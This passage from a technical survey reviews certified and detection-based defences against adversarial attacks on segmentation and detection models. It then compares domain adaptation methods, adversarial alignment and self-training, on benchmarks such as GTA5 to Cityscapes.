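The pixels compete for the same limited change in scores. In the worst case, the attacker spends it on the pixels with the smallest radii, so the number of wrong pixels is at most the largest $n$ for which

$$R_1^2 + R_2^2 + \dots + R_n^2 \le \varepsilon^2$$

with the radii in ascending order and pixels that are already wrong counted as zero. For example, at ε = 0.1 an attacker could change no more than 100 pixels with a radius of 0.01 each. SegCertify certifies each pixel on its own and would have to abstain on all of them, however many there were.

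The table compares the two methods on 1024 × 1024 Cityscapes images, with abstentions counted as errors.

| Perturbation limit | Method | Network runs | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 81.8% | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.5% | 60 |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.1% | 62 |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 77.3% | 0.1 |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.9% | 60 |
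| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.8% | 63 |

SegCertify improves sharply once it has enough samples. With fewer samples it can prove only a lower vote share, so it needs more noise to certify the same radius. Given enough time, it outperforms the Lipschitz network, but only the Lipschitz network is fast enough for live video.

The Lipschitz certificates can still be too weak to be useful. On endoscopy images of polyps, Massena and colleagues could guarantee only that an attack of length 0.1 would make the model miss at most 61% of polyp pixels. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes an attacker can produce any change in the scores within the limit.

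Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, keep SegCertify's test but change the shape of the noise. For each image, they find 500 similar images and add noise only in the directions in which those images vary. On a face segmentation dataset with σ = 0.5, this raised certified accuracy from 27% to 84%.

That comparison makes the new method look better than it is, because the same σ produces different amounts of noise in the two cases and the network was not trained on noisy images. The certificate also covers at most 500 directions of change, while an image has hundreds of thousands of pixel values. It is meant for natural variation between images, and an attacker can choose a direction that the certificate does not cover.

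### Median smoothing for object detectors

Voting doesn't work for bounding boxes, because their coordinates are numbers that differ slightly in almost every noisy copy. Averaging them is possible, but a few extreme values can distort the average. Chiang and colleagues take the median instead. If $h_q(x)$ is the value below which a fraction $q$ of the noisy predictions fall, then for any perturbation shorter than ε,

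$$h_{\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma)}(x) \;\le\; h_{0.5}(x+\delta) \;\le\; h_{\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)}(x)$$

Their settings, σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, give the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If those percentiles for the left edge of a car are pixels 100 and 112, no attack within the limit can move the median edge out of that range, apart from a small margin for sampling error. A box counts as certified if its label can't change and every box within the ranges has an IoU above 0.5 with the true one.

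Certifying a detector is much harder than certifying pixels because the number of boxes varies. If the detector misses one object in a noisy copy, every later box moves up one place in the list, and the method may compare a car with a pedestrian. Chiang and colleagues reduced such mismatches by sorting boxes by position and grouping them by location and class. They also used a separate network to remove most of the added noise before detection.

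Even so, a smoothed YOLOv3 had a certified AP of only 4.2% on COCO. Smoothing also reduced its AP on clean images from 48.7% to 32.0%. With Faster R-CNN, certified AP was 1.5%. Each image needed 2,000 runs of the detector, and Lébé and colleagues consider such methods difficult to deploy where speed is critical.

The certificate may greatly understate the detector's real robustness, since Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) lowered its recall by only 1.1 points. However, DAG was a weak test of segmentation defences, and here it ran for only 20 steps and estimated each gradient from only five noisy samples.

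### Hiding the patch

Certificates against patches rely on the patch's limited area. If the defender makes several copies of the image and hides different parts in each, some copies will contain little or none of the patch. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* introduced this approach for segmentation and called it Demasked Smoothing. An inpainting network fills in the hidden parts so that an ordinary segmentation model can label every pixel.

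Demasked Smoothing offers two guarantees. The recovery guarantee requires a pixel's label to stay the same under attack. The method divides the image into columns as wide as the largest patch the guarantee covers, and makes five copies that each show a different fifth of the columns. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two copies. If a pixel gets the same label in all five copies of the clean image, it will keep that label in at least three after the attack, so the majority label will not change.

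The detection guarantee is that an attack can change a pixel's label only if it triggers an alert. The method makes copies of the image, each with a different strip hidden, and places the strips so that at least one covers the whole patch. It raises an alert at any pixel whose label differs between the original image and any of the copies. This leaves accuracy on clean images unchanged but can cause false alerts.

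On ADE20K, Demasked Smoothing certified 46% of pixels for recovery from a patch covering 0.5% of the image, and 63% for detection of a patch covering 1%. Detection is easier because most of each masked copy of the image remains visible. Both patches are smaller than the billboards in Nesti and colleagues' digital tests, where the billboards covered about 2% to 9% of the image. The method took roughly 11 GPU-seconds per image for recovery and 18 for detection.

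ObjectSeeker, a defence for object detectors, also runs the model on copies of the image with different parts hidden. Its guarantee covers patches meant to hide an object, but not patches meant to make the detector report objects that aren't there.

### Comparing overlapping crops

A segmentation model produces many labels that should fit together, so they can be checked against each other, unlike a classifier's single label. An attacker who wants to avoid suspicion has to keep them consistent. This advantage does not depend on the theory that more outputs make the attack itself harder.

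*Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2018) randomly selects pairs of overlapping 512 × 512 crops from an image, segments each crop separately, and computes the mIoU between the two sets of labels where the crops overlap. The labels mostly agreed on clean images but often disagreed on attacked ones, because a perturbation computed for the full image loses some of its effect when the surroundings change.

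They tested this on Cityscapes with the DAG and Houdini attacks, which were meant to make the model's output look like a picture of Hello Kitty or a single solid colour. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random attacked image is rated more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. The AUC was 91% to 98% with one pair of crops and 100% with five or more.

They also tested an attacker who knew about the check and attacked several random crops along with the whole image. With five or more pairs, the AUC was still 100%. A simpler check, which compared the output before and after blurring the image, did almost as well against ordinary attacks but failed against an informed attacker. In some cases its AUC fell to 0%, meaning attacked images looked more consistent than clean ones.

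An attacker might evade the crop check more often by averaging the gradient over new random crops at every step, as patch attacks do over different positions of a billboard. The attacks in these tests were also unusually ambitious, since they aimed to change almost the whole output. An attack that removed only one pedestrian would leave most labels in the overlap unchanged and might be harder to detect.

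### Comparing a detector with a segmentation model

Chen and colleagues compare the outputs of an object detector and an instance segmentation model. A detection from one model matches a detection from the other if they have the same class and their boxes overlap with an IoU of at least 0.5. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of the shares of each model's detections that have a match. If the detector finds 10 objects, the segmentation model finds 8, and 6 match, the shares are 60% and 75% and the score is 0.67.

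When the attack targeted only one model, the AUC was above 85% for all 30 pairs tested and reached 99.9% for the best pair. Surprisingly, the best pairs had similar architectures and backbones. An attack on one model transferred to the other but caused different errors in each, so their outputs disagreed more than if the second model had resisted the attack.

Chen and colleagues then gave the attacker both models and a loss that also rewarded agreement between them:

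$$L_{total} = \beta L_{con} + (1-\beta)(L_{det} + L_{seg})$$

Here $L_{con}$ measures how similar the two models' proposed objects are, $L_{det}$ and $L_{seg}$ are the models' own losses, and β sets the balance between agreement and damage.

| Attack | Detector mAP | Segmentation mAP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Detector only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Segmentation model only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
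| Both models | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Both models and the check | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

When the attack also targeted the check, the outputs became much more consistent, and both models' accuracy was still ruined. The AUC remained at 0.95 even with β = 0.995, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a better-designed loss might lower it further. The mAP scores in the table also match those of a pair with different backbones. A pair with a shared backbone, the best choice against ordinary attacks, might be easier to fool this way because one perturbation could change both models' outputs together.

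An AUC of 0.95 could still mean frequent false alarms in a car. If the check wrongly flagged 1% of clean frames, a camera recording 30 frames per second would trigger a false alarm about every three seconds.

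## AdaptSegNet and adversarial alignment for segmentation

A segmentation model trained on video game streets mislabels much of a real street, even in an unaltered image. An early remedy was adversarial alignment, which trains the network to fool a domain discriminator. AdaptSegNet, published in 2018, aligned the predicted label maps instead of internal features. It closed roughly a fifth to a quarter of the performance gap between a model trained only on game images and one trained on labelled real images.

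Perfect alignment can cause errors if a class is more common in one domain than in the other. Self-training doesn't have this problem and has since reached much higher scores, although much of the improvement comes from better networks.

### Aligning features at each position

*FCNs in the Wild* (Hoffman et al., 2016) introduced the first domain adaptation method for semantic segmentation. Researchers had already used adversarial alignment for image classifiers, where the discriminator compares whole images. Hoffman and colleagues argued that this loses too much detail for labeling pixels. Their discriminator classifies each position of the last feature grid separately. The features at each position describe the image patch around it, which the network also uses to label that position.

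Training alternates between improving the discriminator and updating the segmentation network. The segmentation network is updated to lower the average of the discriminator's ordinary loss and the same loss with the domain labels swapped. This average is lowest when the discriminator gives every position a 50% chance of coming from each domain.

They also used the typical size of each class. They measured how much of the image each class covers in the source images that contain it, then penalised predictions on target images when a class's share fell outside the usual range. For example, road should cover a large area and traffic signs a small one.

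On GTA5 to Cityscapes, a network with a VGG backbone scored 21.1% mIoU without adaptation, 25.5% with alignment, and 27.1% with both alignment and the size constraints. The road class accounted for over 40% of the gain from alignment, as its IoU rose from 31.9% to 67.4%, while car IoU fell from 67.1% to 63.0%. The method did little for some milder shifts, such as the one between summer and autumn scenes in SYNTHIA, where mIoU went from 71.8% to 71.6%.

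### Aligning the predicted label maps

Tsai, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt Structured Output Space for Semantic Segmentation*, moved the discriminator to the network's output. A rendered street and a real one differ in texture and lighting, but their correct label maps look alike, with road at the bottom, sky at the top and cars on the road. The output is also much simpler than the features, since it has only 19 probabilities per pixel. (A detector has no label map, so alignment for detection works on features.)

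Their method, AdaptSegNet, trains the segmentation network on a source image $I_s$ and a target image $I_t$ with the loss

$$L = L_{seg}(I_s) + \lambda_{adv}\, L_{adv}(I_t)$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the labelled source image. The discriminator $D$ receives the network's map of predicted probabilities $P$ and outputs, for the position at row $h$ and column $w$, the probability that the map came from a source image. Its own loss is

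$$L_d(P) = -\sum_{h,w}\left[z \log D(P)^{(h,w)} + (1-z)\log\left(1 - D(P)^{(h,w)}\right)\right]$$

with $z = 1$ for source and $z = 0$ for target. The adversarial term treats the target prediction $P_t$ as if it had come from the source:

$$L_{adv}(I_t) = -\sum_{h,w} \log D(P_t)^{(h,w)}$$

The adversarial loss at a position in a target map is 2.30 if the discriminator gives that position a 10% chance of being from the source, and 0.69 if it gives it a 50% chance. If the network scatters patches of "building" over a real road, the discriminator can easily recognise them because such patches are rare in the network's source predictions. The network lowers the loss by removing them.

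Each training step has three parts:

1. Run the network on a source image and update it to lower $L_{seg}$.
2. Run it on a target image, and train the discriminator on both predictions with the correct domain labels.
3. Compute $L_{adv}$ for the target prediction and pass its gradient back through the discriminator to update the segmentation network.

The weight $\lambda_{adv}$ is only 0.001, so the labelled images dominate training. Early layers are far from the output, so they may receive little useful gradient from the discriminator. The two-level version therefore adds a second classifier and a second discriminator at an earlier layer, with smaller weights (0.1 for segmentation and 0.0002 for the adversarial term).

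### How much alignment helped

The table gives results for GTA5 to Cityscapes with DeepLab-v2 and a ResNet-101 backbone.

| Training | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Source images only | 36.6 |
| Feature-level alignment | 39.3 |
| Output-level alignment | 41.4 |
| Output-level alignment, two levels | 42.4 |
| Labelled Cityscapes images | 65.1 |

The advantage of output-level alignment is larger than it appears in the table, because feature-level alignment worked at only one of the four weights that Tsai and colleagues tried. At 0.0005, 0.002 and 0.004 it scored between 32.8% and 35.9%, worse than no adaptation. Output-level alignment scored between 40.1% and 41.4% at all four weights. This matters because a developer without target labels can't measure which weight is best. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the domains are too easy to tell apart in the high-dimensional feature space, and that the discriminator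 therefore provides a poor training signal.

The benefits varied by class. Output-level alignment raised the IoU of cars from 49.9% to 76.3%. Aligning at two levels, however, lowered the IoU of traffic signs from 20.1% without adaptation to 14.8%, and that of bicycles from 36.0% to 28.1%. Tsai and colleagues note that small objects are harder to adapt because they easily merge with the background.

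Similar layouts may not fully explain the method's success. Many SYNTHIA images show the street from above, unlike Cityscapes images, yet output-level alignment still raised mIoU from 38.6% to 45.9% over 13 classes. The discriminator may rely more on local patterns, such as which classes border each other, than on overall scene layout.

### An upper bound on target error, and its limit

The theoretical case for alignment rests on a bound that Shai Ben-David and others proved in 2007. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, restate it for a two-class model $h$. Apart from a term that shrinks with more data, it is

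$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda^*$$

The target error $\varepsilon_T$ is at most the sum of three quantities:

- $\varepsilon_S$ is the error on the source, which ordinary training reduces.
- $\tfrac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures the distance between the domains. It is the largest difference between them in how often two models of the chosen type disagree. A discriminator gives a rough estimate of this distance, and alignment reduces it.
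- $\lambda^*$ is the lowest combined error that any single model of that type could achieve on both domains.

Alignment methods try to reduce the first two terms and assume that $\lambda^*$ stays small. Zhao and colleagues showed that alignment can make $\lambda^*$ large. In their example, source inputs lie between −1 and 0, with the upper half in class 1, and target inputs lie between 1 and 2, with the lower half in class 1. The rule "class 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies all inputs from both domains correctly.

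Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input aligns the domains. Both then fill the range from 0 to 1, and no discriminator could separate them. But class 1 is the upper half of the range in the source and the lower half in the target, so any rule that classifies a number correctly in one domain misclassifies it in the other, and the two error rates always add up to 100%.

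Different class frequencies create a further problem. Suppose road covers 40% of source pixels and 30% of target pixels. If the predictions are perfectly aligned, the model labels the same share of pixels as road in both domains. Call that share $p$. At least $|40 - p|$ points of source pixels and $|30 - p|$ points of target pixels must then be wrong, and

$$|40 - p| + |30 - p| \ge 10$$

for every value of $p$. With $p = 35$, each domain has at least 5 points of error. If the model is perfect on the source, $p$ is 40 and the target has at least 10. Training on source labels pushes towards the second outcome.

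Zhao and colleagues proved a general form of this limit for two-class problems:

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)\right)^2$$

The distance $d_{JS}$ is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The formula applies when the true labels $Y$ differ between domains at least as much as the aligned features $Z$ do. In the road example, the bound guarantees only about 0.4 points of error, much less than direct counting does. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may not be the tightest possible.

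They also trained digit classifiers with adversarial alignment on pairs of datasets with different class frequencies. Target accuracy rose within the first 10 iterations and then slowly declined, even as source accuracy kept improving.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that align features and minimise source error "fundamentally flawed" when class frequencies differ between domains. That is too harsh for AdaptSegNet, which improved accuracy. Its alignment is only partial, and a model whose initial error is much larger than the mismatch in class frequencies can still benefit. This mismatch does explain why stronger alignment may stop helping.

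### Translating images, reducing uncertainty and aligning classes

*CyCADA* (Hoffman, Tzeng and colleagues, 2017) was one of several methods that tried to make alignment more precise. It changes the images themselves. One network translates game images into the style of Cityscapes, and another translates them back. A cycle-consistency loss penalises differences between the original image and the one translated back, which discourages the first network from removing or inventing objects. The translated images can then keep their source labels for training.

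CyCADA combined image translation with feature alignment because feature alignment alone can miss low-level differences such as colour and texture. With a VGG backbone, Tsai and colleagues list 29.2% mIoU for CyCADA's feature alignment, 34.8% for its image translation and 35.0% for their own single-level method. They note that their method could be combined with image translation.

*ADVENT* (2018) used the model's uncertainty, measured at each pixel by the entropy of its predicted probabilities:

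$$E = -\sum_{c} P^{(c)} \log P^{(c)}$$

A model trained on the source tends to be confident on source images and uncertain on target images, especially around the edges of objects. Entropy measures this uncertainty. With 19 classes, it is 2.94 if all are equally likely and about 0.34 if one has 95% and the others share the rest. One version of ADVENT adds the entropy of target predictions to the loss. The other trains a discriminator on entropy maps, so that the network learns to produce target maps resembling those of source images. ADVENT reached 45.5% on GTA5 to Cityscapes. Confident predictions can still be wrong, so the method can also reinforce mistakes.

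Matching the domains as a whole can also pair the wrong classes, such as real pavement with rendered road. CLAN addressed this by varying the weight of the adversarial loss between regions of the image, so that it pushes hardest where the classes are poorly aligned. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Classes Matter*, objected that CLAN doesn't tell the discriminator which class it is looking at. Their method, FADA, splits each of the discriminator's two outputs into $K$ classes, so for Cityscapes it has 38 outputs, such as "source road" and "target road". The adversarial loss becomes

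$$L_{adv} = -\sum_{j}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_{jk} \log P(\text{source}, k \mid f_j)$$

where $f_j$ is the feature vector at target position $j$ and $a_{jk}$ is the model's own estimate that the position belongs to class $k$. If the estimate is 70% road and 30% pavement, the loss pulls the features towards source road and source pavement in those proportions.

FADA outperformed AdaptSegNet when both adapted from Cityscapes to four other cities, by 0.9 points in Rome, 1.4 in Tokyo, 3.1 in Rio and 3.6 in Taipei. But FADA's IoU for traffic lights in Taipei was 6.2%, compared with 26.4% for AdaptSegNet. Because the target labels are unknown, FADA relies on the model's own predictions, much as self-training does, and these are least reliable for small and rare classes.

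### Why self-training took over

A discriminator's feedback indicates that part of a label map looks unlike source output, but not which label would be right. Self-training supplies a label for each pixel the network classifies confidently, and it doesn't require the two domains to contain the same share of each class.

The usual version has two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The teacher labels target images and the student trains on those pseudo-labels, along with the labelled source images. After each step, the teacher's weights $\phi$ move slightly towards the student's weights $\theta$:

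$$\phi \leftarrow 0.99\,\phi + 0.01\,\theta$$

This averaging makes the pseudo-labels more stable than the student's own changing predictions. A typical confidence threshold for using a pseudo-label is 0.968.

In *DACS*, Tranheden, Olsson and colleagues (2020) added a way to mix the domains by cutting regions, such as all the cars, out of a source image along its label outlines and pasting them onto a target image. The pasted pixels keep their correct labels, and the rest get pseudo-labels. *Improve Cross-domain Mixed Sampling with Guidance Training for Adaptive Segmentation* (2024) describes the mixed images as an intermediate domain between source and target. DACS scored 52.1% on GTA5 to Cityscapes, but its IoU for trains was zero.

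The next large gain came with DAFormer, which replaced the older convolutional networks with a transformer and added three training strategies. It samples source images with rare classes more often, keeps the features of countable objects close to those learned from ImageNet, and raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training. HRDA, from the same group, then combined small high-resolution crops, which preserve fine detail, with larger low-resolution crops that show the context. Hoyer, Dai and Van Gool (2023) describe both methods in *Domain Adaptive and Generalizable Network Architectures and Training Strategies*.

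MIC, from the same group, hides patches of a target image from the student and trains it to reproduce the teacher's labels for the full image, so the student has to infer the hidden parts from their surroundings. DAFormer, HRDA and MIC scored 68.3%, 73.8% and 75.9%.

How much of this progress came from self-training and how much from the network? Cheon, Balasubramanian and Rameau (2026), in *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, ran the same training methods on both the older DeepLab-v2 and the DAFormer network:

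| Training method | DeepLab-v2 | DAFormer network |
|---|---|---|
| DACS | 55.9 | – |
| DAFormer | 57.6 | 66.7 |
| HRDA | 62.7 | 73.7 |
| MIC | 63.5 | 75.2 |

The newer network added 9 to 12 points regardless of training method. On DeepLab-v2, DAFormer's training strategies improved on DACS by less than 2 points. Even on the older network, self-training scores far higher than alignment. MIC reaches 63.5%, 19 points above the best score in AdaptSegNet's original paper, which was 44.1% for a version with a different adversarial loss.

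Mata, Ranasinghe and Ryoo (2024), in *CoPT*, observe that self-training remains vulnerable to the teacher's mistakes, depends on a good pretrained backbone and does worse on small and rare classes. They consider adversarial alignment hard to optimise and no longer competitive by itself, but note that combining it with self-training led transformers to outperform convolutional networks.

Chen, Rong and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothing Matters*, combined alignment and self-training on a Swin transformer, which computes attention within small windows of the image, but at first didn't get the improvement they expected. The transformer's predictions on target images changed more between training steps than a ResNet-101's, which made both the pseudo-labels and the discriminator's inputs unstable.

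TransDA takes both pseudo-labels and features from a slowly updated copy of the network, much like the teacher in self-training. In its experiments, smoothing the two together was essential. Varying the adversarial weight between samples further helped the transformer but didn't help convolutional networks. Adversarial alignment can therefore still be useful with transformers, but it needs the same stabilising step as self-training.

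### What foundation models added

Vision foundation models are large networks pretrained on huge image collections. Developers can use one as a backbone or take information from it while training a smaller network.

Wei, Ma and colleagues (2025) took the first approach in *Rein++*. They froze several foundation models, trained only the segmentation layers on GTA5 and tested the models on Cityscapes. DINOv2-L, which learned from images without labels, scored 68.1%. This nearly matches DAFormer's 68.3%, although DAFormer trained on unlabelled Cityscapes images and the frozen model's segmentation training used none. Model size wasn't decisive, since a 6-billion-parameter version of InternVL scored only 63.9%.

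Rein++ inserts trainable tokens between the backbone's layers to adjust its features. It trains less than 1% as many parameters as full training does, and it raised the score to 71.9%, still without target images. Self-training on unlabelled Cityscapes images then raised the score to 78.2%. This stage uses mixed images, as in DACS, and masked images, as in MIC. It also uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects without classifying them, to sharpen boundaries.

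CoPT and Cheon and colleagues' method keep a smaller backbone and use foundation models only to guide training. CoPT uses text for guidance because the word "car" is the same for a rendered car and a real one. It trains the segmentation network so that the distances between its classes resemble those between the classes' text descriptions.

Cheon and colleagues use two foundation models, SAM and DINOv3. SAM outlines regions of the target image, and if all the confident pixels in a region have the same pseudo-label, the whole region gets that label. DINOv3 supplies an average feature vector for each class, which serves as a fixed reference point for the segmentation network's features. The baseline, MIC, had an mIoU of 75.2%. Adding DINOv3 raised it to 76.2%, and adding SAM raised it to 77.4%.

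The table lists published scores for GTA5 to Cityscapes, with the IoU for trains as an example of a rare class.

| Method | Main approach | mIoU | Trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptSegNet, two levels | Output alignment | 42.4 | 3.9 |
| ADVENT | Entropy | 45.5 | 1.7 |
| DACS | Self-training | 52.1 | 0.0 |
| DAFormer | Self-training, transformer | 68.3 | 65.1 |
| HRDA | Self-training, transformer | 73.8 | 75.9 |
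| MIC | Self-training, transformer | 75.9 | 80.4 |
| CoPT | MIC with text guidance | 76.1 | 82.1 |
| Cheon and colleagues | MIC with SAM and DINOv3 | 77.4 | 83.4 |
| Rein++ | Foundation model backbone | 78.2 | – |

Small differences near the bottom of the table mean little. When Mata and colleagues retrained MIC, it scored 74.6% instead of the published 75.9%. About half of that drop came from the train class, which fell from 80.4% to 67.2%. CoPT beats the retrained MIC by 1.5 points but the published result by only 0.2.

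The recent scores are also well above the 65.1% that Tsai and colleagues got by training on labelled Cityscapes images, but their network was much weaker, so the gap doesn't show that adaptation now beats real labels. The comparison between rendered and real images is also less clean than it was in 2018, because a foundation model's pretraining data probably includes many real streets, which removes part of the domain shift before adaptation starts.

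Wei and colleagues point out that fog, rain, snow and night are underrepresented in the pretraining data. Darkness has also been harder for self-training methods. When Mata and colleagues compared methods for adapting from Cityscapes to night-time images of Zurich, HRDA scored 55.9%, MIC 55.8% and CoPT 56.2%.

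## Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN and adversarial alignment for detection

Adversarial alignment for detection works on features inside the network. Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN, published in 2018, used one discriminator for the whole image and another for individual objects. For a detector trained on game images, it raised the average precision for cars on real streets from 30% to 39%.

Later experiments showed that aligning whole scenes too strictly can make a detector worse. A 2024 comparison under equal conditions found that weak baselines had made the field's progress look greater than it was. There, alignment added 2.6 points by itself but only 0.2 when combined with self-training.

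### Two discriminators and a consistency term

*Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Object Detection in the Wild* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes shifts in the whole image, such as lighting or style, from shifts in the objects, such as their size or the angle of view, and uses a separate discriminator for each.

The image-level discriminator classifies every position of the backbone's last feature map as source or target. Detection images are large, so a batch contains only one source image and one target image, but each image supplies about 2,000 positions, which gives the discriminator enough training examples.

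The instance-level discriminator receives the feature vector of each proposed box, just before the detector assigns a class. Target images have no labelled boxes, so the discriminator depends on the region proposal network, which learned to locate objects from source images alone. If the proposals miss the objects in target images, the discriminator compares source cars with patches of target road.

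A consistency term tries to make the proposals less dependent on the domain by penalising disagreement between the discriminators:

$$L_{cst} = \sum_{i,j}\left\| \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{u,v} p_i^{(u,v)} - p_{i,j} \right\|_2$$

Here $p_i^{(u,v)}$ is the image-level discriminator's probability that position $(u,v)$ of image $i$ comes from the target domain, $|I|$ is the number of positions, and $p_{i,j}$ is the instance-level discriminator's probability for box $j$. If the image-level probabilities average 0.7 and a box's probability is 0.4, that box adds 0.3 to the loss.

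The argument for this term uses Bayes' theorem. For a domain $D$, a box $B$ and an image $I$,

$$P(D \mid B, I)\,P(B \mid I) = P(B \mid D, I)\,P(D \mid I)$$

If the discriminators agree, then $P(D \mid B, I) = P(D \mid I)$, and the equation reduces to $P(B \mid I) = P(B \mid D, I)$. Given the image, the box predictions then do not depend on the domain, which is what the developer wants from the proposal network.

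The total loss is the detection loss plus 0.1 times the sum of the three adaptation terms.

### The gradient reversal layer

The discriminators have to lower their loss while the backbone raises it. AdaptSegNet does this in separate steps, using swapped domain labels to update the segmentation network. Chen and colleagues compute both updates in a single backward pass with a gradient reversal layer, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced for image classifiers.

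The gradient reversal layer sits between the main network and a discriminator and has no weights to learn. It passes features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back. Suppose that increasing a feature would raise the discriminator's loss at a rate of 0.2. Ordinary gradient descent would reduce the feature, making the domains easier to tell apart. The reversal layer passes back −0.2 instead, so the backbone increases the feature. If the adversarial loss has a weight of 0.1, the backbone receives −0.02 plus the gradient of the detection loss.

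The discriminator's weights come after the gradient reversal layer, so they receive the normal gradient and the discriminator keeps learning to separate the domains.

### What each component added

The table shows the scores that Chen and colleagues reported at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Alignment | SIM10k to Cityscapes, AP for cars | Cityscapes to Foggy Cityscapes, mAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 18.8 |
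| Image level | 33.0 | 25.7 |
| Instance level | 35.8 | 26.3 |
| Both levels | 37.9 | 26.6 |
| Both levels and consistency | 39.0 | 27.6 |

When the detector is adapted from game images to real ones, using both discriminators gives nearly the sum of their separate gains. In fog, either one alone helps almost as much as both together, perhaps because fog changes the objects and their surroundings in much the same way. The consistency term adds about one point in both cases.

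Which level of alignment works better also depends on the domain shift. Between KITTI and Cityscapes, which used different cameras, image-level alignment raised the AP for cars from 30.2% to 36.6%, while instance-level alignment raised it to 34.6%. Image-level alignment was also more robust when Chen and colleagues resized the target images. They suggest that a mismatch in scale shifts the proposals away from the objects, so the instance-level discriminator compares the wrong regions.

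On the same pair of datasets, they measured how well the best of the top 300 proposals overlapped each true object. The average overlap was 18.8% without adaptation, 28.5% with both discriminators and 30.3% with the consistency term added, so the term improved the proposals slightly.

### Why aligning everything can hurt

Differences in class frequency limit how well alignment can work for segmentation, and differences in the number and arrangement of objects cause a similar problem for detection. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Object Detectors* (2021) gives the example of a source image with one object and a target image with several. A discriminator that takes the whole scene as input could separate the domains by the number of objects, and the backbone could then fool it only by removing information that the detector needs.

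Saito, Ushiku and colleagues (2018) showed the damage in *Strong-Weak Distribution Alignment for Adaptive Object Detection* by adapting a detector from PASCAL VOC photographs to Clipart, a set of 1,000 cartoon-like images with the same 20 classes. Most of the photographs focus on one or two objects, while the drawings usually contain more. Strict alignment of whole-image features lowered mAP from 27.8% to 25.6% on the drawings and from 77.5% to 73.6% on the photographs. Their own implementation of Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN lowered mAP on the photographs to 66.4%.

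Background is another obstacle to alignment. If cars cover 5% of the feature map, the other 95% of the positions that the image-level discriminator processes contain road, buildings and sky. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a review by Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), reports that other researchers attributed their limited gains from adversarial alignment in detectors to this imbalance. The review covers models that must work in unseen domains, but the same imbalance exists when target images are available.

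Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, add that whole-image alignment can make objects and background look more alike to the network, which reduces recall and makes boxes less accurate. They also describe the proposal stage as a bottleneck:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{image}) = \sum_{\text{proposals}} p(\text{output} \mid \text{proposals and image}) \times p(\text{proposals} \mid \text{image})$$

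The sum runs over every set of boxes that the first stage might propose for a target image, so the output depends on both the proposals and what the later layers do with them. If no proposal covers an object, adapting the later layers can't recover it.

This dependence is one reason the theoretical bound behind alignment for classifiers doesn't carry over directly to detectors. The bound assumes a fixed distribution of inputs, but a detector's second stage gets its inputs from the first stage, and alignment changes those inputs. Deshmukh and colleagues recommend measuring the stages separately, for example by reporting the proposals' recall and the classification accuracy when the detector is given the true boxes. A single mAP score can hide a loss in one stage if another stage improves.

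### Strict on texture, loose on scenes

Saito and colleagues reserve strict alignment for colour and texture, which can change without changing what the objects are. Their local discriminator applies 1 × 1 filters to the features from an early layer of the backbone, so each of its predictions depends on a small patch of the image.

For whole scenes, they use a weaker form of alignment based on the focal loss:

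$$L = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

$p$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the image's correct domain. With γ = 0, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, and an image with $p = 0.5$ produces a gradient on the discriminator's raw score five times as large as an image with $p = 0.9$ does. With γ = 5, the default, the ratio is about 12,000. Training therefore does little to align images that the discriminator classifies easily, and mainly aligns those that already resemble the other domain. On Clipart, these tended to be drawings of a single object.

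The full method also adds summary features from both discriminators to the features of each proposed box during training, which stabilises the discriminators. The table gives mAP for the first two target datasets and car AP for the third.

| Alignment | VOC to Clipart | Cityscapes to Foggy Cityscapes | SIM10k to Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 | 20.3 | 34.6 |
| Strict, whole scene | 25.6 | 27.5 | 31.8 |
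| Weak, whole scene | 36.4 | 29.1 | 36.4 |
| Full method | 38.1 | 34.3 | 40.1 |
| Trained on labelled target images | – | 40.3 | 53.1 |

Strict alignment helped when adapting from Cityscapes to Foggy Cityscapes because both contain the same scenes, so every source image has an exact counterpart. It reduced accuracy on the other two dataset pairs, which have no such matching images.

These experiments also cast doubt on parts of Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN. Saito and colleagues' implementation scored 34.2% on SIM10k to Cityscapes, slightly below the score without adaptation and well below the published 39.0%. They saw no benefit from the consistency term. Adding instance-level alignment to their own weak alignment lowered AP from 36.4% to 35.8%, which they attribute to inaccurate proposals in the target domain.

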